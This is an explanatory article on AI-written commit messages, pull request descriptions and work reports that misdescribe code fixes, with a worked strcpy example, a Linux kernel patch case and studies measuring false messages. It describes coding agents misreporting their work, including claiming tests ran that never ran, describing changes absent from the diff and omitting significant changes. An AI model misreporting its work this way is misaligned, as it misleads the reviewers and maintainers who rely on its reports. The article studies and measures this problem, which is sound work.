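# When AI-written explanations misdescribe a bug or security fix

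## What the text attached to a fix claims, and how it can be false

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write many fixes for software bugs and security holes. They also write text explaining what was wrong, what the change does, and how they checked it. Developers rely on this text because it is quicker to read than code, and some of it stays in a project's history for years. But the text can be false, and published rates of false or misleading text range from about 2% to about 70%, depending on the kind of text and what the researchers counted.

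A *rationale* is any text that a model attaches to a fix to explain what the fix changes, why, or how the model checked it. A rationale is *unfaithful* if the code change, the bug or the record of the work contradicts it or does not support it, or if it hides a significant change. This definition does not depend on intent, so a model that misread the code and one that made up a test both produce unfaithful rationales.

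### Who reads what, and when

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores a project's history as a series of changes called commits. The core of a commit is its *diff*, the exact lines it adds and removes. Reviewers read the diff before they accept a change, and anyone can look it up afterwards.

The *commit message* is the description stored with the commit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks contributors to describe a change in plain English so that a reviewer can verify that the code behaves as they intend. Most Linux machines run secondary versions of the kernel, and the maintainers of those versions also need the message to see which individual patches to take from the main version. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is the company's unit of change) allows for hundreds of readers over the years. Many of them search the history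 and read only the first line, which should tell them enough that they don't need to open the code.

A *pull request* is a proposed code change with a title and description, which a developer or a program submits for review before merging. The code-hosting site GitHub shows the description and discussion on one tab and the commits, automated checks and diff each on their own tab, according to its *Pull requests* page. One description can cover several commits. *Coding agents* are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps to finish a programming task. The description is their main channel to human reviewers, according to Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. The text may change during review. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, rewrites the title and description as it responds to comments, according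 to *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025). If a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so the pull request needs approval from somebody else, who may well know the task only from the description.

Automated program repair systems generate patches for faulty programs, often with a *root-cause explanation*. The root cause is the defect that produces a failure, as opposed to the place where the failure appears. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* that developers read the explanation while deciding whether to trust the patch.

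The last type is the *work report*, a coding agent's own account to the user of what it did and established. Its reader is usually someone who handed over a task, went away and came back. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reader, the agent that resumes the job in a later session and may have little besides the earlier reports to go on.

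### One small bug and four false accounts

Take a C function that stores a user's name in a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, 16 bytes long:

```c
static char name[16];

int set_name(const char *input)
{
    strcpy(name, input);
    return 0;
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends a C string, regardless of the destination's size. A 15-character name fits with its zero byte, but a 40-character name runs past the end of the destination and overwrites whatever the program keeps next in memory. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives this bug its standard name, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input".

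Suppose a user enters a 40-character name and the program crashes some minutes later, while saving a file. The save routine is where the failure shows; the root cause is the unlimited copy in `set_name`. The user's bug report asks for long names to be cut short. A model returns a diff of three lines:

```diff
-    strcpy(name, input);
-    return 0;
+    return snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);
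```

The replacement, `snprintf`, writes no more than the limit it receives, here 16 bytes, so it truncates a long name instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. It also returns the length of the whole input, so `set_name`, which used to return 0 every time, now returns 40 for a 40-character name. This example assumes that the rest of the program treats only negative numbers as errors, so nothing breaks today and the patch is correct.

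A faithful rationale for the diff might read: "Long names overflowed the 16-byte buffer in set_name. Replace strcpy with snprintf, which cuts them to fit. set_name now returns the input's length instead of 0. Compiled, not tested." The variations that follow change only this text and keep the diff the same.

Suppose the model writes, "Check the length of the input and return an error if it is too long." Nothing in the three lines compares lengths or rejects long names. This is what Gong and colleagues call a *phantom change*, one that the rationale describes but the diff does not contain. A developer who believes the sentence may delete a length check elsewhere in the program because they expect `set_name` to reject long names. Users' long names would then be clipped without warning.

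Or the model writes, "Fix a crash caused by input that lacks its final zero byte," which gives the *wrong root cause*. The program crashed because the user's 40-character name was too long, and the name did have its zero byte. The fix still works, but the next developer looks for a fault in the code that reads the input and doesn't check for any other copies made without a length limit.

A third version ends, "Ran the test suite with a 40-character name; all tests pass." The agent only edited the file and compiled it. The tests might well pass if somebody ran them, but the sentence would still be a *claimed test that never ran*. Linux developers record who tested a patch in a line marked "Tested-by". Under the Linux kernel documentation, authors should remove that line if the patch has since changed substantially, because a test of an earlier version is no evidence about a later one.

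The hardest version to spot is an omission, as in "Replace strcpy with snprintf so that long names no longer overflow." Every word of that sentence is true, but it leaves out the new return value. This makes the new return value an *undisclosed change*, a significant change that the diff contains and the rationale omits. Someone who remembers the old behaviour and later writes `if (set_name(input) != 0)` to catch errors will get an error for every name except an empty one. Omissions belong in the definition for this reason, and *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test set for detecting mismatches between commit messages and code, includes them alongside exaggerations and misstatements. How much a message may leave out is a matter of judgement, but failing to mention a corrected indent would not make it unfaithful.

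### What to check a rationale against

The diff is nearly always available, and it shows exactly what changed. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the program can compare it line by line with the rationale and find a length check that the rationale describes but the diff doesn't contain, or a return value that the rationale doesn't mention.

The sentence about the missing zero byte is harder to refute this way, since the three lines do change how the program copies its input. To reject it, the reviewer has to know the input that triggered the bug, the bug report, and the surrounding code. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues had people judge root-cause explanations, they provided the faulty program, the model's patch, the bug report, the tests that trigger the failure, and the project developers' own patch. A reviewer facing a new bug doesn't have a developers' patch to compare against.

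Neither the diff nor the bug shows whether a test ran. That information is in the *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, commands and results. Some products expose it. GitHub links to the session logs in each of Copilot's commit messages, and in *Introducing Codex*, OpenAI promises that its Codex agent will cite terminal logs and test outputs. If a commit message has no such link, readers can check its claims about testing only by running the tests again.

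The diff, the bug and the trajectory bear on different questions, so a sentence can agree with two of them and not with the third. "Replaced strcpy with snprintf after reproducing the overflow" fits the diff and the bug, but is false if the agent never ran the program. "All tests pass, so the overflow is gone" may fit the trajectory, but if no test uses a name longer than 15 characters, the passing tests are no evidence that the overflow is gone.

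Yang and colleagues label a claim unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicts it or if it identifiably goes beyond what the records establish. They leave a claim unresolved if the evidence is missing or cannot settle the point, so the absence of a test does not by itself make it unfaithful.

### A wrong patch and a false rationale

None of the four false accounts changed the code. A patch can work or fail whether or not its rationale is faithful, so all four combinations can occur. For the lower row of the table, suppose the model had kept `strcpy` and enlarged the buffer from 16 to 64 bytes. This would be a *plausible patch*, meaning one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. It would pass the only test here, which uses the 40-character name from the report, but it would be incorrect because a 64-character name would still overflow the buffer.

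| | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct patch** (`snprintf`) | "Cut long names to fit the buffer. set_name now returns the input's length." | "Return an error if the name is too long." |
| **Incorrect patch** (64-byte buffer) | "Enlarge the buffer so that the reported name fits. Longer names can still overflow." | "Enlarge the buffer. Names can no longer overflow." |

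The honest account of the failed patch is more useful to a reviewer than it may seem because it states exactly what remains to be done. The false account of the working patch is a problem for quality control because tests check only the code. The code passes, and the false sentence enters the project's history alongside the passing results. Yang and colleagues conclude that evidence of a successful task does not show that the report about it is accurate.

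Whether an explanation is accurate and whether its patch works are separate questions, but they are related. Nguyen Tung and colleagues want to detect bad explanations because they think a model that has misunderstood a bug is less likely to have fixed it. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it misleads in cases like the missing-zero-byte explanation, which is attached to a patch that works.

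### How researchers count mismatches

The measured error rate depends on whether a study counts whole texts or single statements. Yang and colleagues distinguish the report, an agent's complete account at one point in a conversation, from the claim, a single checkable statement within it. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) labels each commit message as a whole. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, a commit message with one claim is unfaithful 5% of the time, but a work report with ten claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

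Liu and colleagues gave their labellers a decision tree for judging which generated messages were false. Labellers first checked whether the message meant the same as the one a human wrote for that change. If it didn't, they checked whether it was obviously inconsistent with the code, the task or itself. They marked cases "unsure" if judging them would need further facts about the project.

Usually two people label the same items, and researchers report how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters, because two people who both answer "faithful" most of the time will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

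κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two people label 100 rationales. Both call 80 faithful and 10 unfaithful. They disagree on the other 10, and each calls 5 of those unfaithful. They agree on 90% of the rationales. But each uses "unfaithful" 15% of the time, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

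Agreement between labellers also depends on when researchers measure it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agreement between the labellers of commit messages was 0.30 in a first pilot round, 0.38 in a second, and 0.96 after they had talked through their disagreements. The first two scores better indicate how hard it is for two people working alone to see the same mismatch, since the 0.96 reflects a consensus reached through discussion.

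Hand labelling is slow, so for large collections researchers often use an automatic detector and test it on a labelled sample. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that are flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pull requests have unfaithful descriptions, and a detector flags 40 pull requests, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Counting the flagged pull requests would give a rate of 4% instead of the true 5%.

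Precision also depends on how common unfaithful messages are. Take a detector that catches 90% of unfaithful messages and correctly passes 90% of faithful ones (its *specificity*). If half of all messages are unfaithful, its precision is 90%. If only 20 in 1,000 are, it catches 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 16%. For their test set, Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn accurate commit messages into false ones, which make up well over a third of the set. A detector's precision on such a set may not carry over to an ordinary project.

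Finally, some accounts are partly right. "Add bounds checking to set_name" would lead a reader to expect a check, and there is none, although `snprintf` does respect a bound. Gong and colleagues used three labels: aligned, partially aligned and misaligned. Their overall mismatch rate uses a strict definition that counts only clear misalignment, but their list of mismatch types also includes partial cases. If 3 of 100 descriptions are misaligned and 7 are partially aligned, the strict rate is 3% and the rate including partial cases is 10%. Unresolved claims also affect the rate. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful only if they have established that at least one of its claims is unfaithful, and they keep reports with unresolved claims in the total, which makes the rate too low if some of those claims are false.

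## A Linux kernel patch whose message left out a removed attribute

In March 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin submitted a small patch to the part of Linux that records and prints what the kernel is doing. Steven Rostedt, who maintains that code, accepted it, and it went into Linux 6.15. That June, at the Open Source Summit North America, Levin presented the patch as a good example of what language models can do, and disclosed that a model had written all of it, including the commit message. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), an article on the Linux news site LWN, reports that Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. The day the article appeared, readers noticed that the patch had also removed the `__read_mostly` attribute, a change the commit message didn't mention.

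The patch tidied up working code and did not fix a bug, but it is a useful case because its review is unusually well documented. The diff, message and review thread are public, and the two people who checked the patch later wrote about what they had missed.

### The diff against the message

The tracing code uses a hash table of event types to look up how to print each event. The table is an array of 128 short lists called buckets. An event's number determines its bucket, so a lookup searches one short list instead of the whole table. The patch replaces the tracing code's own bucket calculation with functions from `hashtable.h`, a file of hash table code that Levin had written for the whole kernel.

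The message for the patch *tracing: Use hashtable.h for event_hash* (Levin, 2025) has three short paragraphs. They announce the conversion to `hashtable.h`, give simpler and more maintainable code as the reason, and explain why a constant has a new name. The diff adds 7 lines and removes 12.

| Change in the diff | Covered by the message? |
|---|---|
| Includes `hashtable.h` | Yes, as part of the conversion |
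| Replaces the constant `EVENT_HASHSIZE` (128) with `EVENT_HASH_BITS` (7) | Yes, with the reason: the constant now gives the size in bits, and 2⁷ = 128 |
| Declares the table with `DEFINE_HASHTABLE` | Yes, as part of the conversion |
| Drops `__read_mostly` from the declaration | No |
| Removes the hand-written bucket calculation from two functions | Yes, as part of the conversion |
| Searches, adds and deletes entries through the ready-made functions | Yes, as part of the conversion |

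The attribute was at the end of the line that declared the table, and that line had to change anyway. The patch replaced it with a line that used `DEFINE_HASHTABLE` and didn't include the attribute.

A reviewer who has just read about a conversion expects to see a new declaration replace the old one. The removal of `__read_mostly` would have been much harder to overlook if it had been the only change in the diff. The model could also have kept the attribute without extra work. An LWN reader with the username adobriyan pointed out that the kernel has a variant for this purpose, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`.

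In March, Rostedt described Levin's patch in its review thread as "mostly a clean up" and reported a slight conflict with other new tracing code. Rostedt asked only that Levin adapt the patch to that code, and Levin sent the adapted version the same day. Rostedt's comments did not mention the marking.

### What the marking did

Processor cores keep copies of memory in blocks called cache lines, typically 64 bytes long. When one core writes to any part of a line, the other cores have to discard their copies and fetch the line again, even if they only need a neighbouring variable that hasn't changed. `__read_mostly` places a variable in a separate section of memory, with other variables that the kernel reads often but seldom writes. Without it, the variable may end up next to one that changes constantly. Lookups still return the right answer, but some may take longer.

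The performance loss for this table is probably tiny. On a 64-bit machine, the table stores an 8-byte pointer for each of its 128 buckets, so it takes up 1,024 bytes, or 16 cache lines' worth. Only the cache lines at its two ends can also contain other data, and together they hold at most 8 of the buckets. Another LWN reader, comex, made this argument without the arithmetic and added that removing the marking might even be an improvement. Newer kernel guidance reserves the marking for tightly packed data, which doesn't include a large, sparse hash table.

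Rostedt came to a similar view. The table changes only when the machine boots or when somebody loads or unloads a module, so at first the removal looked like a bug. But the table is used only to print traces, where speed is not critical, and Rostedt concluded that the marking could probably go. Still, the removal "should have been a separate patch". It would then have had its own message, and the maintainer could have decided whether to accept it.

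Levin's testing was unlikely to expose the change, because the table returns the same events with or without the marking. The reader adobriyan requested a fix in a comment worded like a prompt to a chatbot, but no fix seems to have followed. Levin agreed that the omission was an issue with the patch, but described the discussion as "bikeshedding", programmers' slang for arguing over trivia.

### What the maintainer inferred from silence

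Rostedt explained the oversight in a comment under Corbet's article, using the username nevets. I attribute the account to Rostedt because the username is "Steven" spelled backwards, Rostedt signed off on Levin's commit as merged, and Levin's reply in the discussion mentions having sent the patch "to Steve". Rostedt missed the removal because Rostedt believed Levin had written the patch, and "that's not something that he would have lightly removed without mentioning it" (nevets, 2025, in *ReviewGPT*).

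This is an inference from silence. Levin would have mentioned a removal and the message mentions none, so there is probably none to look for. The strength of that inference depends on how often the writer mentions removals. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 cleanup patches drop something like this marking, and that a careful author mentions it nine times out of ten. Then 955 patches have messages that mention no removal, and 5 of those patches contain one. That is about 0.5%, compared with 5% of all the patches. If the writer mentions a removal only one time in ten, the figure is 45 of 995, or 4.5%, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from the silence.

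The first set of numbers is plausible when the patch was written by a person the reviewer knows. Someone who deletes a marking by hand usually knows they have done so and expects a colleague to ask why. The reviewer has no such grounds with generated text, because the model produced a new declaration and a message about the conversion without anyone having to decide to remove the marking. Levin couldn't supply the missing sentence either, because Levin had "missed it too". Levin had felt comfortable sending the patch because of knowing `hashtable.h` so well, but knowing the new code didn't reveal that a marking had disappeared with the old code.

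Rostedt could not tell from the commit that the usual inference didn't apply. Git recorded Levin as the author. Levin's "Signed-off-by" line certified the right to submit the code, which the kernel's rules don't limit to the person who wrote it.

The inference can fail even with a human author, and it had already failed with Levin. In October 2012 he posted an earlier version of the same conversion, *tracing output: use new hashtable implementation* (Levin 2012), with a two-sentence message. That patch also dropped `__read_mostly` without mentioning it, and Rostedt approved it 37 minutes later. The kernel evidently never adopted it, since the hand-written table was still there in 2025. The new declaration in the 2012 patch is identical to the one the model produced 12 years later. The model may have learned it from public archives of kernel patches, though the names are obvious enough that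 it could have chosen them independently.

A human expert made exactly the same mistake in the old patch, though comex thought a human would have been less likely to make it. One model-written patch message is no evidence that models leave out more than people do, but this one does show a reviewer relying on the habits of someone who hadn't written the text.

In another comment from the same day, included in LWN's *Comments on "Supporting kernel development with large language models"* (2025), Rostedt recalls that the patch looked like the work of a script. Rostedt had guessed that it came from a new static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and had considered asking Levin about it. So suspecting that a tool was involved wasn't enough to prompt a closer look while Levin's name was on the patch. Rostedt was sure that knowing the patch was entirely generated would have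 led to a deeper review, and that this would have caught the removal. That may be right, but it is a judgement in hindsight, and Rostedt had approved the same omission in 2012.

Unlike Rostedt, the reader comex concluded from the omission that the removal must be a mistake, because the message would have mentioned an intentional one. Levin's admission confirms this conclusion. But comex's reasoning is no safer as a general rule than Rostedt's, because a generated message could also leave out a change that the user had asked for.

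Levin suggested that tool-generated patches should perhaps have a tag. But he said the project had accepted them without one for over a decade, and asked why it should start now. Rostedt replied that the missing marking was a "red herring" and that the real issue was transparency. Kernel developers have long used Coccinelle, a tool that rewrites C code according to a script, and they normally say so in the commit message. Rostedt also includes the script so that others can check it.

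### The kernel's disclosure rules in late 2026

The project started using a disclosure tag but dropped it within the year. As of late 2026, contributors must still disclose substantial AI-written material, but they no longer have to label it in a fixed format.

The Linux kernel documentation's current rule, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, applies when a tool, rather than one of the people who signed off the patch, created a meaningful amount of the contribution. One of its examples is a commit message that a generative AI tool wrote when given the patch. Spelling corrections and mechanical renaming are exempt. Contributors should disclose where the content came from, both in the commit message and in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The guidelines suggest listing the tools, the prompts, the affected parts and the tests. Contributors must understand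 and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review.

These guidelines would clearly cover Levin's 2025 patch. Following them would not have added the missing sentence to the message, because Levin didn't know there was anything to add. But Rostedt would have known not to assume that the omission was Levin's own.

In the debate that followed the 2025 disclosure, Levin and others proposed a tag for AI-assisted patches, while Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, LWN reported. The project's first written policy on AI assistants came with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the policy, AI-assisted patches should carry an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the model. A patch by Corbet and Brauner (2026), *coding-assistants: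 simplify attribution*, shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags.

In October 2026 Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits examined from the Linux 7.3 cycle had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that the project needed clear expectations even if some people disregarded them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to any rule against particular tools and wanted developers to understand what they were doing. Antipov's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал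 ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* (2026) reports that by 26 October the requirement was gone from the documentation and the patch-checking script.

Maintainers who relied on the tag had the same problem as Rostedt, since they could conclude little from its absence. Suppose models had helped with 40 of every 100 of those commits and every tag was honest. Then 30 of the 90 untagged commits would still have involved a model. Antipov reports that developers expected a few informative sentences to help a reviewer more than an identical line in every patch.

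The guidance on where those sentences should go is less clear. The written guidelines mention both the cover letter and the commit message. But maintainers agreed in an October discussion that the information didn't need to be in the commit message and suggested the cover letter instead, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A reviewer would see it there, but Git doesn't store the cover letter with the commit, so a developer who looks up the change years later would have to find the original email.

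Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. The August 2026 version also requires AI assistants that find and fix bugs to state explicitly if they could not build or test the fix, or could not reproduce the bug, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

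## Commit messages generated from a diff: a hand-labelled study

Levin's patch is a single case, so it doesn't show how often generated commit messages are false. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne, read 804 generated messages against their diffs. The models' task was simpler than most of what coding agents do, because each model only had to describe a finished diff, with no bug to diagnose and no tests to report. Even so, between 14.2% and 21.6% of the messages were false, depending on the model.

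### Three models and a decision tree

The diffs came from CommitBench, a public collection of commits from over 72,000 GitHub projects. Liu and colleagues tried four open models with only a written instruction, and three that they first fine-tuned (trained further) on CommitBench examples. They kept the models with the highest BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a generated message shares with the one the developer wrote.

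The fine-tuned models scored much higher, at 15.1 to 17.5, than the others, which scored 8.6 to 9.7 even though two of them were about ten times larger. The fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and CCT5, a specialised model with only 220 million parameters that had already been trained on 1.5 million code changes and their commit messages.

Each model generated commit messages for 268 randomly chosen diffs. Two of the authors then labelled the messages using their decision tree, first comparing each message with the developer's and then looking for inconsistencies. They labelled obviously inconsistent messages *hallucinations*, the usual term for model output that contradicts its input or invents content. Messages that differed from the developer's without any inconsistency were labelled informative if they stated what changed, and uninformative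 if they were as vague as "Minor refactoring in VRaptor".

| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developer's message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Different but informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Uninformative | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| **Hallucination** | **19.5%** | **21.6%** | **14.2%** |
| Hallucinations that conflict with the code change | 17.2% | 19.8% | 13.1% |

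The percentages correspond to about 148 hallucinated messages, and about 134 of those conflict with the code change. They misread the diff or mention something it doesn't contain. The few others are incoherent, copy their input or don't describe the change. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models to write code review comments, 42.8% to 47.0% of the comments were hallucinations. That task is harder because a reviewer has to understand the code and also find a problem in it.

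The rates for commit messages exclude most omissions, because the labelling rules let a message count as informative even if it overlooks parts of the change. The kernel message that didn't mention `__read_mostly` would probably have passed. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example from the data project Apache Hudi. The developer's message describes support for a new way of partitioning data. A model given the diff and the code's dependencies wrote "Refactor partition config options and fix instant write logic", which describes side edits but misses the commit's purpose.

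### The Nomad patch

To illustrate a conflict with the code, Liu and colleagues use a patch to Nomad, a HashiCorp program that runs applications on a cluster of machines. Nomad's servers keep their records in step through a protocol called Raft. After a severe outage, an operator can restart the cluster from a single surviving server by listing it in a recovery file, `peers.json`, according to Nomad's *Outage recovery*. The patch changes how a server reads that file. Without the declarations and error handling, it comes to this:

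```diff
-configuration = ReadPeersJSON(peersFile)
+if ProtocolVersion < 3 {
+    configuration = ReadPeersJSON(peersFile)
+} else {
+    configuration = ReadConfigJSON(peersFile)
+}
```

CCT5 generated the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues call this a misrepresentation because the new code checks for versions below 3, and they interpret the patch as adding support for those versions.

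The diff doesn't support this. Before the patch, every server called `ReadPeersJSON`. Afterwards, servers below version 3 still call it, and only those at version 3 or above call the new function. The old call appears as an added line because it moved inside the `if`, so someone reading quickly can easily mistake it for the new behaviour.

Other sources support the Raft version given in CCT5's message. According to a comment in HashiCorp's *peersjson.go*, `ReadPeersJSON` reads a legacy format that cannot include server IDs. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *How to recover single-node Nomad cluster after IP change?* explains that the file's format depends on the Raft version and that version 3 has an ID field. The developer's own message also mentions support for "raft 3 protocol peers.json". CCT5's message has the right version, and the label looks like a mistake, though it is debatable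 whether the patch fixes something or adds it.

Another published example is also debatable. A PHP patch corrected the name of a variable passed to a function, and Llama described the change as fixing a typo. The labellers marked that description as a hallucination, though many programmers would call a wrong variable name a typo.

The two doubtful examples show that the labellers' near-perfect agreement after discussion doesn't guarantee correct labels, since two people can persuade each other of the same misreading. After the pilots, the labellers split the remaining messages between them and checked each other's work, so many labels began as one person's judgement. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate for all 148 hallucination labels.

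The "unsure" labels matter more for the rates. If every unsure message were false, the rates would be 25.1% for CCT5, 38.0% for Llama and 29.5% for Qwen, and CCT5 would go from second worst to best. Leaving the unsure messages out of the total gives 20.7%, 25.8% and 16.8%. Many of the unsure messages give a reason for the change that the diff can neither confirm nor refute, so some wrong root causes could be among them. With 268 messages per model, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. The study supports a false-message rate of around one in five for these models, but not a reliable ranking of them.

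### Scores that might reveal a false message

Liu and colleagues also tested whether 26 automatic scores could pick out the messages they had labelled as hallucinations. The scores draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Overlap with a reference text.** BLEU is one such score. Another comes from a classifier that estimates whether one text follows logically from the other. Both need the developer's own message, which doesn't exist yet when a model is writing the message for a new commit.
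- **Similarity to the diff.** A model converts the message and the diff into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists align.
- **Model confidence.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. The average logit or probability of the chosen tokens indicates how confident the model was.
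- **Attribution.** These scores estimate how strongly each token of the input influenced each token of the message.

For attribution, the influence of input token *i* on output token *t* is

A(i, t) = xᵢ × ∂yₜ/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's numerical representation of the input token and the derivative measures how much the output yₜ responds to a small change in it. To score a whole message, Liu and colleagues take the largest influence on each output token and average these maxima over the message. One variant considers only input tokens on the diff's plus and minus lines. A low value for that variant suggests that the model wrote the message without making much use of what had changed.

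In one example, Qwen reviewed a code change that added the argument `false` to a function call. Its comment suggested passing `tlsClientConfig`, which both the old and the new code already passed. The words copied from the code had high logits, so a confidence check would have missed the error. But the influence of the added `false` was only 0.009, compared with 0.137 for the most influential token.

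Liu and colleagues evaluate the scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen sound message. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect ranking would give 100%. The best single result they report for commit messages is 61.7%, for similarity to the diff. Contrary to their expectation, the hallucinated messages resembled their diffs slightly more than the sound ones did. BLEU has a ROC-AUC of 35.4%, so hallucinations tend to have lower BLEU scores than sound messages. Ranking messages from low BLEU to high would give 64.6%, which is slightly better than the reported best but still weak.

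Combining the scores in a logistic regression, a formula that weights each score and adds them up, raises the ROC-AUC to 75.3%. The combination does about as well without the reference texts, so it could in principle run on new commits. Confidence gets the most weight, but high logits suggest a sound message when they come from Qwen and a false one when they come from Llama. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama is overconfident.

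I would not rely on the 75.3%. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights to their labelled messages and don't describe testing them on other messages, which usually makes results look better than they are. The combinations also classify only 76.0% to 78.9% of messages correctly. Since about a fifth of the messages were hallucinations, a program that labelled every message as free of hallucination would be right about as often.

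### What newer models do

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the hand labelling with current models. The closest test is in *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had six larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write messages for 1,000 commits. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then checked whether each message mentioned a modification absent from the code. It flagged 0% to 1.5% of the messages.

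That is far below 14%, but the two studies differ too much to treat the gap as progress. Wan and colleagues removed unusually long commits and gave the models related issues and pull request discussions along with the diff. Their question about absent modifications is also narrower than Liu and colleagues' label, which includes misreadings of changes that are present.

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, is another weak point. On 300 messages that people had also labelled, it was right about phantom changes 90.3% of the time, but going by the published precision and recall, it passed roughly a fifth of the messages that people had marked as false. It also rated only 49.6% of human-written messages free of phantom changes. I doubt that developers invent changes in half of their messages, especially since the same messages scored between 48% and 49% on three unrelated qualities.

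Still, the rate of false commit messages has probably fallen. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) planted small behavioural changes in short functions and checked whether a model's summary reflected them. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the changes, and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. The models were describing code rather than diffs, but a model that misreads code less often should also write fewer false commit messages.

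Liu and colleagues rejected larger models for low BLEU scores and never labelled their output, which may also have raised the rates they reported. BLEU measures how closely a message's wording matches the developer's, and Wan and colleagues' results show that this has little to do with accuracy. FIRA, an older tool, beat five of the six large models on BLEU, yet the judge found phantom changes in about 31% of its messages. The judge found none in GPT-4.1's messages, although its BLEU score was among the lowest.

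Two other 2026 papers report figures for commit messages that don't measure whether the messages are true. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) rates 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages as high quality because they state what changed and why, which a false message can also do. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, report an average semantic similarity of 0.72 for coding agents' commit messages and 0.68 for people's. The agents' higher score is no evidence that their messages are more accurate, because similarity to the diff went with slightly more hallucinations in the Melbourne sample. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), two people rated generated messages for correctness, but for only 50 commits and on a graded scale.

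### Asking a model to find the mismatch

One can show a language model the message and the diff and ask whether they match, instead of computing scores. *HalluJudge* (2026) does this for review comments, checking each comment's claims against the code change. The main benchmark for commit messages, by Zhang and colleagues, has 52,127 pairs of messages and diffs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 19,967 false messages by altering accurate ones in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, adding a plausible change that never happened or leaving out a significant one. In a manual check of 700 altered messages, only 6 were still accurate.

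Zhang and colleagues report that six open models caught an average of 85.95% of false messages but recognised only 63.8% of accurate ones. These two figures appear to be swapped. For the model gpt-oss-20B, the average of the catch rates they list for each type of false message, weighted by the number of messages of that type, is 79.92%. They list the same figure as its success rate on *accurate* messages. The models therefore caught an average of 63.8% of the false messages and passed 85.95% of the accurate ones. The table uses the corrected figures.

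| Model | Accurate messages passed | False messages caught | Added change caught | Omission caught | Wrong purpose caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 82.7% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 84.7% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89.1% | 79.9% | 95.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.5% | 73.1% | 84.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 62.9% | 59.7% | 54.6% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 84.6% | 59.8% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |
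| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 22.1% | 17.4% | 26.1% | 16.4% |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues told Kimi-K2 to reason step by step, it caught 92.5% of the false messages but accepted only 77.6% of the accurate ones.

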